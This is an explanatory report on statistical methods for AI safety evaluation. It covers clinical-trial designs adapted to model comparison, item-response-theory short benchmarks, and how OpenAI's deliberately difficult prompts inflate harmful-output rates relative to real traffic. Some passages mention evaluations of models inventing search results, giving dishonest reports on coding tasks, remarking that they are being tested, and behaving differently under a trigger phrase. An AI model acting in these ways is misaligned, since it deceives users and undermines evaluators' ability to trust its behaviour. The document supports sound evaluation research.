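An *adaptive enrichment* trial starts by randomising patients regardless of their marker values and may restrict recruitment later. As Tu and Renfro (2024) describe in *Latest Developments in "Adaptive Enrichment" Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology*, researchers compare the treatment's effect across markers at one or more interim analyses. Rules set in advance then determine whether they continue with everyone, recruit only the group that seems to benefit, or stop.

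Tu and Renfro give the example of the MICRO trial of ontuxizumab, an antibody for advanced colorectal cancer. The researchers had several candidate markers but no known cut-offs, so at the interim analysis they tested a range of cut-offs for an interaction with treatment. No marker predicted benefit, and the drug looked ineffective overall, so they ended the trial early. Tu and Renfro caution that the trial may have been too small to detect modest interactions.

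An evaluator could similarly give two versions of a model 200 prompts in each of ten categories, then spend the rest of the budget on the category where the new version looks worst. This design could suit language models better than cancer patients, because it needs outcomes to arrive quickly relative to recruitment. But if harmful answers are very rare in a category, 200 prompts will probably produce none, and the evaluator may drop the category after learning little about it.

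The design estimates the effect in the group chosen at the interim look, but the first-stage data exaggerate it. Suppose the two versions are equally safe in all ten categories. The category where the new version looks worst will still show, on average, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors by chance alone. Fresh prompts from that category give an unbiased estimate. A final test that uses data from both stages must account for how the category was chosen.

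### Keeping cases that responded

In *randomised withdrawal*, researchers give everyone the drug, keep those who seem to respond, and randomly assign them to continue or to switch to a placebo. The FDA gives the example of a trial of nifedipine, a treatment for chest pain caused by spasms in the heart's arteries, in 28 patients already taking the drug. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave early, compared with none of the 13 who continued.

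The trial estimated the effect of continuing nifedipine among patients who already seemed to do well on it. It could not show how many new patients would respond, or which ones. Campbell and colleagues say the design may also underestimate side effects, because people who can't tolerate the drug leave in the first phase. In one heart-rhythm trial that FDA describes, researchers included a placebo group during screening, and 19 patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Reporting only on patients who survived screening would have left out those deaths.

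A chatbot study could give every volunteer the warm chatbot for a month, keep those whose loneliness increased, and randomly assign them to continue with it or switch to the neutral one. The comparison would show whether continuing made things worse for these users. The researchers would need to report the first month separately, including how many volunteers dropped out and why.

An evaluator who suspects that a memory feature causes a model to give harmful answers could run many prompts with memory on, keep those that drew a harmful answer, and rerun each with memory on and off. They should compare the two reruns with each other, rather than comparing the first run with the rerun without memory, because some prompts would draw a harmless answer the second time even with memory on (regression to the mean). In a blood-pressure trial that the FDA describes, about a quarter of patients who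 had not responded to a three-drug treatment did respond when researchers assigned them to it again.

### Fixing the predictor in advance

An evaluator who tries enough subgroups or cut-offs will probably find one where two models appear to differ. With ten independent subgroups, each tested at the 5% level, and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The evaluator should therefore build the predictor on separate data and fix it before the test. Matsui (2013), in *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine*, says that a complete specification of a genetic predictor includes its genes, their weights, the formula that combines them and the cut-off. For a harm classifier, the evaluator would fix the version, its instructions and the score at which it flags a prompt.

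Researchers who have only one dataset can split it. In the *adaptive signature* design that Matsui describes, they build a predictor on one part of the trial and test the treatment in the patients from the other part whom the predictor flags. An evaluator who does this with prompts should keep all versions of a template on the same side of the split, so that the predictor doesn't train on near copies of the test prompts.

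When the cut-off is the only unknown, researchers can search for the best one and correct for having tried many. They record the strongest treatment effect across all the cut-offs, then shuffle the treatment labels several thousand times and repeat the search each time. The shuffled results show how strong an effect the search can find by chance. When two models answer the same prompts, an evaluator could do the shuffling by randomly choosing, for each prompt, whether to swap the models' labels.

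### Sharing the error rate

Testing flagged and unflagged prompts separately at the 5% level gives almost a 10% chance of a false alarm if the models don't differ in either group. Evaluators can keep that chance at 5% by planning the tests together.

In a *fixed-sequence* plan, the evaluator tests flagged prompts first and tests unflagged ones only if the first result is significant. Both tests use the 5% level. If the models don't differ, the evaluator will reach the second test only after a false alarm in the first, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. But Antoniou and colleagues point out that this plan assumes the treatment is unlikely to work in unflagged cases unless it works in flagged ones. Models A and C violate that assumption because they differ only on unflagged prompts. The evaluator would usually stop after the first test and miss the difference.

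A *fallback* plan avoids this problem by testing the whole population first. In Matsui's example, researchers test everyone at the 3% significance level and, if the result isn't significant, test flagged cases at 2%. At the stricter 2% threshold, the evaluator would need about 1,460 prompts per model instead of 1,140 to detect the difference between models A and B on flagged prompts with 80% power. The whole-population test also needs a representative or correctly weighted sample.

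A significant result for the whole population doesn't show that the effect exists in both the flagged and unflagged groups. Antoniou and colleagues warn that a benefit confined to flagged patients can produce an overall effect and lead doctors to treat unflagged patients needlessly. Similarly, model B could be safer than model A across all traffic only because it is safer on flagged prompts.

Each interim look also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds must account for all the looks together. The B-47 researchers planned three looks before the final analysis. If they had used a 5% threshold at four evenly spaced analyses, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been about 13%. Instead, they required much stronger evidence at the earlier looks, which allowed them to set the final threshold at 0.049, close to the usual 0.05. An evaluator who checks the results after every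 batch of prompts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

### Comparing models in pairs

When two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should compare their answers prompt by prompt. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 flagged prompts, with these results:

| | B harmful | B harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 12 | 28 | 40 |
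| A harmless | 8 | 952 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 36 prompts on which the labels differ. If the models were equally likely to fail, those prompts should split about evenly, with 18 on each side. The test statistic is

(28 − 8)² / (28 + 8) = 11.1,

which gives a p-value of about 0.001. An evaluator who treated the same 40 and 20 harmful answers as coming from separate sets of prompts would get about 0.009.

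The improvement comes from the 12 prompts on which both models failed. If the models failed independently, both would fail on only about one prompt, and McNemar's test would also give a p-value of about 0.009. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare models report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores.

### Prompts that share a template

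McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets often include many versions of the same request. If a model fails on one wording, it will probably fail on others, so 20 wordings give much less information than 20 unrelated prompts.

The usual approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 50 templates with 20 wordings each, and *ρ* is 0.3 for the differences between A and B. The variance is then 6.7 times as large, and the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The p-value in the McNemar example rises from 0.001 to about 0.2.

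Evaluators can estimate this effect from their own data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that adds a term to the ordinary variance for each pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the average. Evaluators can also resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

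### What each design allows an evaluator to claim

The FDA wants drug labels to describe how researchers selected patients and to name the groups they did not study. For example, researchers tested whether tamoxifen prevents breast cancer in 13,000 women whom a risk calculator, the Gail model, had identified as high-risk. The FDA approved the drug for people the calculator identifies as high-risk. A claim about an AI model could similarly name the classifier used to select the test prompts or users.

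| Design | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Flagged cases only | "On prompts that this classifier flags, model A gives harmful answers more often than model B." |
| Both groups as strata | "The difference is 2 points on flagged prompts. On unflagged prompts we found no difference, but we can't rule out a small one." |
| Adaptive enrichment | "The new version is worse on role-play prompts, a category we selected at an interim look under a rule set in advance." |
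| Randomised withdrawal | "Among users who became lonelier with the warm chatbot, those who kept using it were lonelier a month later than those who switched." |
| Strata weighted to the population, or a large random sample | "Across all traffic, model A's rate of harmful output is 0.1 points higher than model B's." |

The claim about all traffic requires far more unflagged prompts than the claim about flagged prompts. With 1,140 prompts in each group, the margin of error on the difference across all traffic would be roughly 0.13 points, larger than the difference itself. Most of it would come from the unflagged group, because that group represents 95% of the traffic.

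## Can a few well-chosen prompts replace a whole safety benchmark?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with a method for judging the answers, that evaluators use to compare models. Many of the prompts help little with the comparison because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. An evaluator with a record of earlier models' answers can find the prompts that separated those models and give a new model only those. The record is then the predictor, and the evaluator chooses prompts by how well they separate models rather than by how often they produce harmful answers.

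The usual tool is *item response theory*, which test designers developed for exams and use for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

### Difficulty, discrimination and information

The two-parameter version of the theory gives the probability that a model passes a prompt, meaning that the judge accepts its answer as safe:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)]).

Here *θ* is the model's latent safety level, which researchers infer from its answers. The prompt's difficulty, *b*, is the safety level at which a model passes it half the time. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. With *a* = 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 82% of the time, and a model one unit below it passes 18%. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from a table of which past models passed which prompts. The scale is arbitrary, so they usually set the past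 models' average to 0 and their standard deviation to about 1.

The *information* in a prompt, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much one answer narrows the uncertainty about *θ*. With *a* = 1.5, a prompt that the model passes half the time has information of 0.56. A prompt that it passes 98% of the time has 0.04, about 13 times less, and so does one that it fails 98% of the time. Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the estimated level is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Ten prompts that the model passes half the time give a standard error of about 0.42. The evaluator would need about 128 prompts that the model passes 98% of the time to reach the same standard error.

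The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* uses the formula for red teaming. A model passes by resisting an attack, and *b* is the attack's strength. The chapter recommends building a bank of attacks with known difficulty and discrimination, from which evaluators can draw a broad screening test, a hard test of one category or an adaptive test.

### Choosing each prompt from the answers so far

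In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator estimates the model's level, gives it the most informative prompt at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Suppose the bank has prompts of every difficulty *b*, all with *a* = 1.5. The evaluator first assumes the new model is average, at 0, and gives it a prompt with *b* = 0. The model passes, which raises the estimate to 0.49, so the next prompt has *b* = 0.49. Another pass raises the estimate to 0.87. The model then fails a prompt with *b* = 0.87, and the estimate falls to 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.62. After ten prompts the error would be about 0.4. The evaluator stops when the error is small enough or the budget runs out.

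These estimates assume that the new model's safety level comes from the same bell curve as those of past models. Without an assumption like this, the best estimate of the model's level after a single pass would be infinite.

Hofmann and colleagues applied this method to capability tests in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). With ten prompts, it reduced their measure of ranking error by 9.9 places compared with random prompts. With 500 prompts, the reduction was only 0.8 places.

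### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the largest item response theory analysis of safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team collected answers to 5,255 prompts from up to 192 models, with one answer per model and prompt. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three cover truthfulness, harm that depends on context, and needless refusal of harmless requests. The team labelled the answers using each benchmark's own judging method, then removed unanswered prompts and prompts on which every model got the same label, leaving 5,067.

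An exam may have thousands of test takers, but here the prompts far outnumbered the models. If a prompt happens to split a small group of models perfectly, an ordinary fit pushes its estimated discrimination towards infinity, and the evaluator then selects it. To measure this problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided the models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 38% of that discrimination because of regression to the mean. When the researchers changed the fit to discourage extreme values, the figure rose to 76%.

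For the main test, they held out a quarter of the models and used the rest to fit the formula and choose prompts. They then predicted the held-out models' full scores from the short tests. They repeated this with 20 random splits. For comparison, they made the same predictions from random prompt sets of the same size.

The benchmarks seemed to measure three separate traits, so the researchers built a fixed 25-prompt test for each. The error in the table is the root mean square error, a typical gap between the predicted and full scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the short test put the models in the same order as the full set.

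| Trait | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Careful choice cut the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but by only 3% for contextual harm.

Adaptive selection helped most when the test was very short. On three benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones and reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 prompts, the reduction in error fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random prompts predicted the score at least as well as adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score across all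 eight. Adaptive selection had 22% less error on that score with 25 prompts, and random selection needed about 55 prompts to match it.

A ten-prompt test cuts the number of answers needed to evaluate one more model by 97% to 99%, but the test must first be calibrated. HarmBench had 296 usable prompts, so calibrating on 192 models takes about 57,000 answers. Each later model saves 286 answers, so it would take about 200 later models to save as many answers as the calibration used. That number is much lower if the calibration answers are already on file.

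### Recovering a ranking from six prompts

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how few prompts can reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models. They used published results for four benchmarks and ran 29 models on two more. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models, calibrated on the others, and compared the short test's ranking of the ten with the full benchmark's. The table gives the number of adaptively chosen prompts needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the same number of random prompts achieved.

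| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection immediately finds the few AIR-Bench prompts with very high discrimination. Random selection had caught up by about 50 prompts, which Spagliardi and colleagues attribute to random samples including some of those prompts by chance. On HarmBench, random selection matched adaptive selection from the start. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

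Poor calibration may explain the SafetyBench result, since the researchers estimated two numbers for each of 11,435 prompts from only 19 models. However, WMDP had the same limitation and did better. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and prompt estimates when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve.

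A correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for many errors in ranking models of similar safety. If ten models are listed in order of safety and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every model is in the wrong place, but the correlation with the true order is still 0.94. A developer checking whether a retrained model is safer than its predecessor is often comparing models that would be adjacent in such a ranking.

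An adaptive test also gives each model different prompts, so the evaluator can't compare answers prompt by prompt with McNemar's test. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed subset when comparability matters most. Their best fixed subsets needed 80% to 99.8% fewer prompts than the full benchmark on the benchmarks where adaptive selection beat random selection and reached 0.90.

### A safety level is not a rate

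An adaptive test tends to select prompts that the model passes about half the time. If the prompt bank is large enough, a very safe model and a very unsafe one will both fail about half of their prompts, but the safe model's prompts will be harder. The failure rate in the test is therefore useless as an estimate of the prevalence of failures.

The latent level is also hard to interpret as a rate. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found that models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart on the latent scale. A regulator would want to compare their failure rates, which are 43 and 1 per thousand prompts.

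An evaluator can turn the level into an expected benchmark score by averaging *P* over all the prompts in the benchmark. But that score still describes the benchmark's prompts, not real traffic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a reduced test shows that fewer prompts can reproduce the full benchmark, but doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

Calibrating on representative prompts would not solve the problem when harm is rare. Suppose 192 models each gave harmful answers to 0.02% of unflagged prompts, as model A does, independently of one another. About 96% of those prompts would draw no harmful answer from any model, and the evaluator would drop them as uninformative. Active testing, a related method, avoids this by sampling each prompt with a known probability to estimate the rate itself.

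The two-parameter formula also treats safety as a single trait. In the eight-benchmark study, one trait explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could therefore raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise reporting the traits separately.

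A single benchmark can measure several traits at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted HarmBench results from 81 models. They predicted held-out answers clearly better when they gave each model separate levels for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text probably depends more on what it memorised than on its willingness to refuse. Ai2, a research institute, reports a similar split in the WildJailbreak benchmark, where the harmful prompts track safety and the harmless ones track general reasoning. Two models could therefore get the same level from a ten-prompt test and still fail in different ways.

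### New models and new failures

Both safety studies chose their held-out models at random, so the calibration set included close relatives of many of them. Of the 192 models in the larger study, 36 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A developer testing a new frontier model faces a harder problem, because that model may be unlike any in the calibration set.

Results from capability benchmarks suggest that it matters a lot whether the new models resemble the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from at most 50 prompts. When the old and new models came from the same pool, the better of the two methods based on item response theory cut the error by about 30% compared with averaging a random sample. A simple regression on a random sample cut it by 37%. But when the researchers calibrated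 on weaker models and tested on the strongest, most of the methods could not beat the average of a random sample.

*Random Is Almost Enough* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing prompts by calibrating on older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. On average, a method based on item response theory was off by 2.27 percentage points, random sampling by 2.01, and the paper's own method by 1.73. The paper's method draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which five earlier models' scores best match their scores on a larger pool, so it uses past models only to reject unrepresentative samples.

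Spagliardi and colleagues say that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on the set of models tested. The blog version of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* says that future models will need their own calibration and validation. That would mean running the full benchmark on a good number of new models, which short tests are meant to avoid. Short tests look safer for frequent checks on successive versions of one model during development, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose, although a training change could still produce a failure that no earlier model showed.

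Such a failure is the hardest case for this kind of selection. Suppose a 400-prompt benchmark includes 20 prompts about drug doses that every earlier model passed. Calibration drops them because they never distinguished between models. If a new model fails all 20, its score on the full benchmark falls by five points, but a short test built from informative prompts can't detect the failure. A random sample of 25 prompts from the full benchmark would include at least one of the 20 about 73% of the time.

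Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detect odd failures by checking whether a model fails easy prompts while passing hard ones. They tested this check on models instructed to act with extra caution, either in their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. It flagged 90% and 97% of those runs, respectively, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But they used 196 HarmBench prompts, and a ten-prompt adaptive test would contain too few easy prompts for the check to work well. The check also can't use prompts that the calibration has removed.

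Stanford AIMS Lab recommends setting a minimum number of prompts for each category of attack, which would keep prompts about drug doses in the test if someone had thought to make them a category. An evaluator can also add a random sample of the dropped prompts. If the calibration had dropped 100 of the 400 prompts, including all 20 about drug doses, a random sample of 25 dropped prompts would include at least one about drug doses more than 99% of the time.

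## How far do deliberately difficult prompts misstate the rate of harmful outputs?

Difficult prompts can make harmful outputs look about 40 to more than 1,000 times as common as they are in ordinary use. These figures come from comparing two failure rates that OpenAI has published for several of its models, one on conversations that earlier models handled badly and one in real ChatGPT traffic. The gap varies so much across models and types of harm that no single correction removes it.

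### OpenAI's challenging prompts

OpenAI releases each major model with a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model for safety. OpenAI's first tests for disallowed content, the Standard evaluations, became much less useful once new models passed nearly all of them. The company therefore built a new set, the challenging prompts, from ChatGPT conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond well. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that it made this set harder on purpose so that the scores would still be informative.

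OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports the share of new answers that a grading model judges not to break OpenAI's policies. It cautions, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

Readers can infer that the real rate of harmful outputs is lower than the rate on deliberately difficult prompts, but not how much lower. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, and a reader might guess that the real rate was 2% or 0.2%. In a pilot test for the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI also ran the model on representative prompts. It estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, so about 0.05% would violate it.

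OpenAI still uses challenging prompts. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the same kind of test with the same warning, though the score is now called the safe completion rate. The card gives similar warnings about its tests for users under 18, its fixed set of jailbreak prompts and a set of coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also have sections on challenging prompts. The practice seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 in November. A Polish news report, Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, mentions tests on difficult prompts in which the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 refused slightly more legitimate requests.

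OpenAI selects prompts for its tests of factual errors, or hallucinations, in a similar way. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect how often ChatGPT makes factual errors in production.

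The three sets probably distort the rate by different amounts. The user-flagged set starts from known failures, so even the earlier models might do better on a second attempt (regression to the mean). The fact-heavy set wasn't selected for past errors, but its answers contain more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with two claims has a 4% chance of containing an error and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. OpenAI reports both the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with at least one, and selecting fact-heavy prompts inflates the second much more than the first.

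### Dividing the score by ten

OpenAI does correct for difficulty in one test, which measures whether a model treats users differently according to their names. A simulated user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI picked the test's more than 600 prompts because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5 Instant's published score of 0.0101 therefore corresponds to about 0.101 on the prompts themselves.

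Dividing the scores by ten does not distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.0093, and the three confidence intervals would overlap just as much without the division. But OpenAI describes the divided score as an expected difference in biased answers, which is correct only if the difficult prompts inflate that difference tenfold for every model.

Dividing test scores by the same number is unlikely to give the right overall rate for every model. Suppose prompts like those in the test make up 5% of traffic, and an older model gives biased answers to 20% of them and to about 1.05% of the rest. Its overall rate is then about 2%, so dividing its test score by ten gives the right answer. A newer model halves the rate on the difficult prompts but not on the others. Its test score falls to 10%, which gives an estimate of 1% when divided by ten. Its true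 overall rate is about 1.5%, because half of the older model's biased answers came from ordinary prompts, where the newer model is no better. The estimate is therefore too low by a third.

The factor of ten is also only a round estimate. GPT-5.5 Instant's score would be about 0.020 if the real factor were 5, and about 0.005 if it were 20. Dividing the confidence interval by ten leaves out this uncertainty.

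### Forecasting from random conversations

Finding out how much difficult prompts inflate the rate of harmful outputs requires measuring that rate in real traffic. Williams and colleagues measured it for four deployed models, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used roughly 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the other models.

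The main purpose was to see whether OpenAI could forecast, before release, how often a new model would misbehave. For GPT-5.4, the researchers picked user messages at random from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They kept the part of each conversation up to and including the chosen message, called the *prefix*, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grading model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine mostly involve dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search, though one covers remarks in the model's reasoning that it is being tested.

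The researchers compared the forecasts with the rates in two weeks of GPT-5.4's real conversations, beginning a week after its release. They used the same graders for both.

The simulated rate needs no correction for selection because the prefixes come from random traffic. If 25 of 100,000 simulated replies are hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues made 60 such forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three models. The forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

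### How large the inflation was

Nine of the 20 categories also have a set of challenging prompts. The table compares GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe outputs on those prompts with its measured rate in production. The inflation factor is the first rate divided by the second.

| Category | Unsafe on challenging prompts | Incidents per 100,000 replies in production | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
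| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The challenging prompts also put the harms in the wrong order of frequency. Graphic violence was more than twice as common as sexual content in the test, but only an eighth as common in production.

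Dividing every category's rate by the same number can't correct figures like these. If an evaluator divides by 276, the median of the seven factors above zero, graphic violence comes out at about 61 incidents per 100,000, four and a half times too high, and sexual content at about 24, four and a half times too low. Non-violent wrongdoing and extremism stay at zero with any divisor, even though the production rate for non-violent wrongdoing was 11.4 incidents per 100,000, which implies about 80 cases in the production sample.

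The factors differ partly because some challenging prompts resemble a smaller share of traffic than others. The inflation can't exceed 1/*f*, where *f* is now the share of traffic that resembles the test prompts. A factor of 1,234 therefore means that conversations like those in the violence set make up at most about 0.08% of traffic. For sexual content, the limit is 1.6%. A factor of zero suggests that the remaining harm comes from conversations unlike the test prompts.

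An evaluator can't reliably correct the scores with one fixed divisor per category, because the right divisor changes from model to model. For hate, it was about 1,026 for GPT-5, 418 for GPT-5.1, 118 for GPT-5.2 and 146 for GPT-5.4. Dividing GPT-5.2's score by GPT-5's divisor would have given about 2 hateful replies per 100,000, when the real rate was 17.8. GPT-5's divisor is imprecise because it is based on only about 23 hateful replies in production, but sampling error of that size could not explain the ninefold drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

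Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the unsafe share on the hate prompts fell from 11.7% to 2.1%, while the rate in production rose from 11.4 to 17.8. Perhaps OpenAI's training fixed the kind of failure found in the prompt set but not other kinds. The two measures also diverged for non-violent wrongdoing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement on the challenging prompts, from 7.7% unsafe to zero, but the production rate fell only about 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4.

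Challenging prompts are still useful despite these gaps, because they elicit far more failures to study. GPT-5.4 produced about 169 graphic depictions of violence per 1,000 replies to these prompts, compared with 0.14 per 1,000 in random traffic.

### Whether the direction of change carries over

Even if challenging prompts misstate the rate of harmful outputs, a developer might still use them to predict whether a new model will do worse in production than its predecessor. Williams and colleagues tested this for the nine categories across three model changes, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Random traffic predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and challenging prompts in 7. The table lists the six cases where challenging prompts predicted the wrong direction.

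| Category and model change | Incidents per 100,000 in production | Unsafe on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
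| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

Three of the six misses came from the extremism prompts, which no model failed. The test therefore predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. The set seems very small. In later system cards, models score 0.981, 0.962, 0.943 and 0.925 on extremism, which match one, two, three and four failures out of 53. With 53 prompts, a model that fails on 2% of such conversations has about a one in three chance of a perfect score. These three misses therefore reflect a floor effect and a small sample more than misleading prompts.

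Without the ties, challenging prompts gave the right result in 7 of 10 cases and random traffic in 9 of 10, a difference too small to show that one method is better. Even with the ties, only random traffic was right in five cases, and there were no cases where only challenging prompts were right (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.06). The true uncertainty is larger because the cases share models and categories. Among the 14 smaller changes, challenging prompts were right nine times and random traffic eight times.

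A few of the misses are still hard to explain by chance or a floor effect. For violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts gave the wrong direction for both of the large changes. A developer who relied on them would have expected GPT-5.1 to be worse than GPT-5, but its rate in production was lower by almost half.

The two methods also disagreed about a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On the challenging prompts for sexual content, the safe share rose only slightly, from 0.944 for GPT-5.5 to 0.948. In simulated random traffic, disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. For gore, the new name for the violence category, the safe share on challenging prompts fell from 0.800 to 0.708, but the simulation found no significant change. These are forecasts, so they don't show which method was right. The rise in sexual content was also significant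 only under a lenient test, with a 10% threshold and no correction for the number of categories.

### Calibrating against earlier models

Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction than a divisor. For each category, they used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to fit the relationship

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

where *x* is the unsafe share on challenging prompts and *q* is the rate in production. They then put in GPT-5.4's unsafe share and read off a forecast. The slope *α* describes how closely the two rates move together. A fixed divisor for a category amounts to assuming that *α* is 1, so that doubling the unsafe share doubles the rate in production. With *α* at 0, the challenging prompts have no influence on the forecast.

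The table compares these forecasts with those from random traffic. All rates are per 100,000 replies, and the values of *α* come from refitting the published, rounded figures.

| Category | *α* | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from random traffic | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.40 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
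| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 0.16 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
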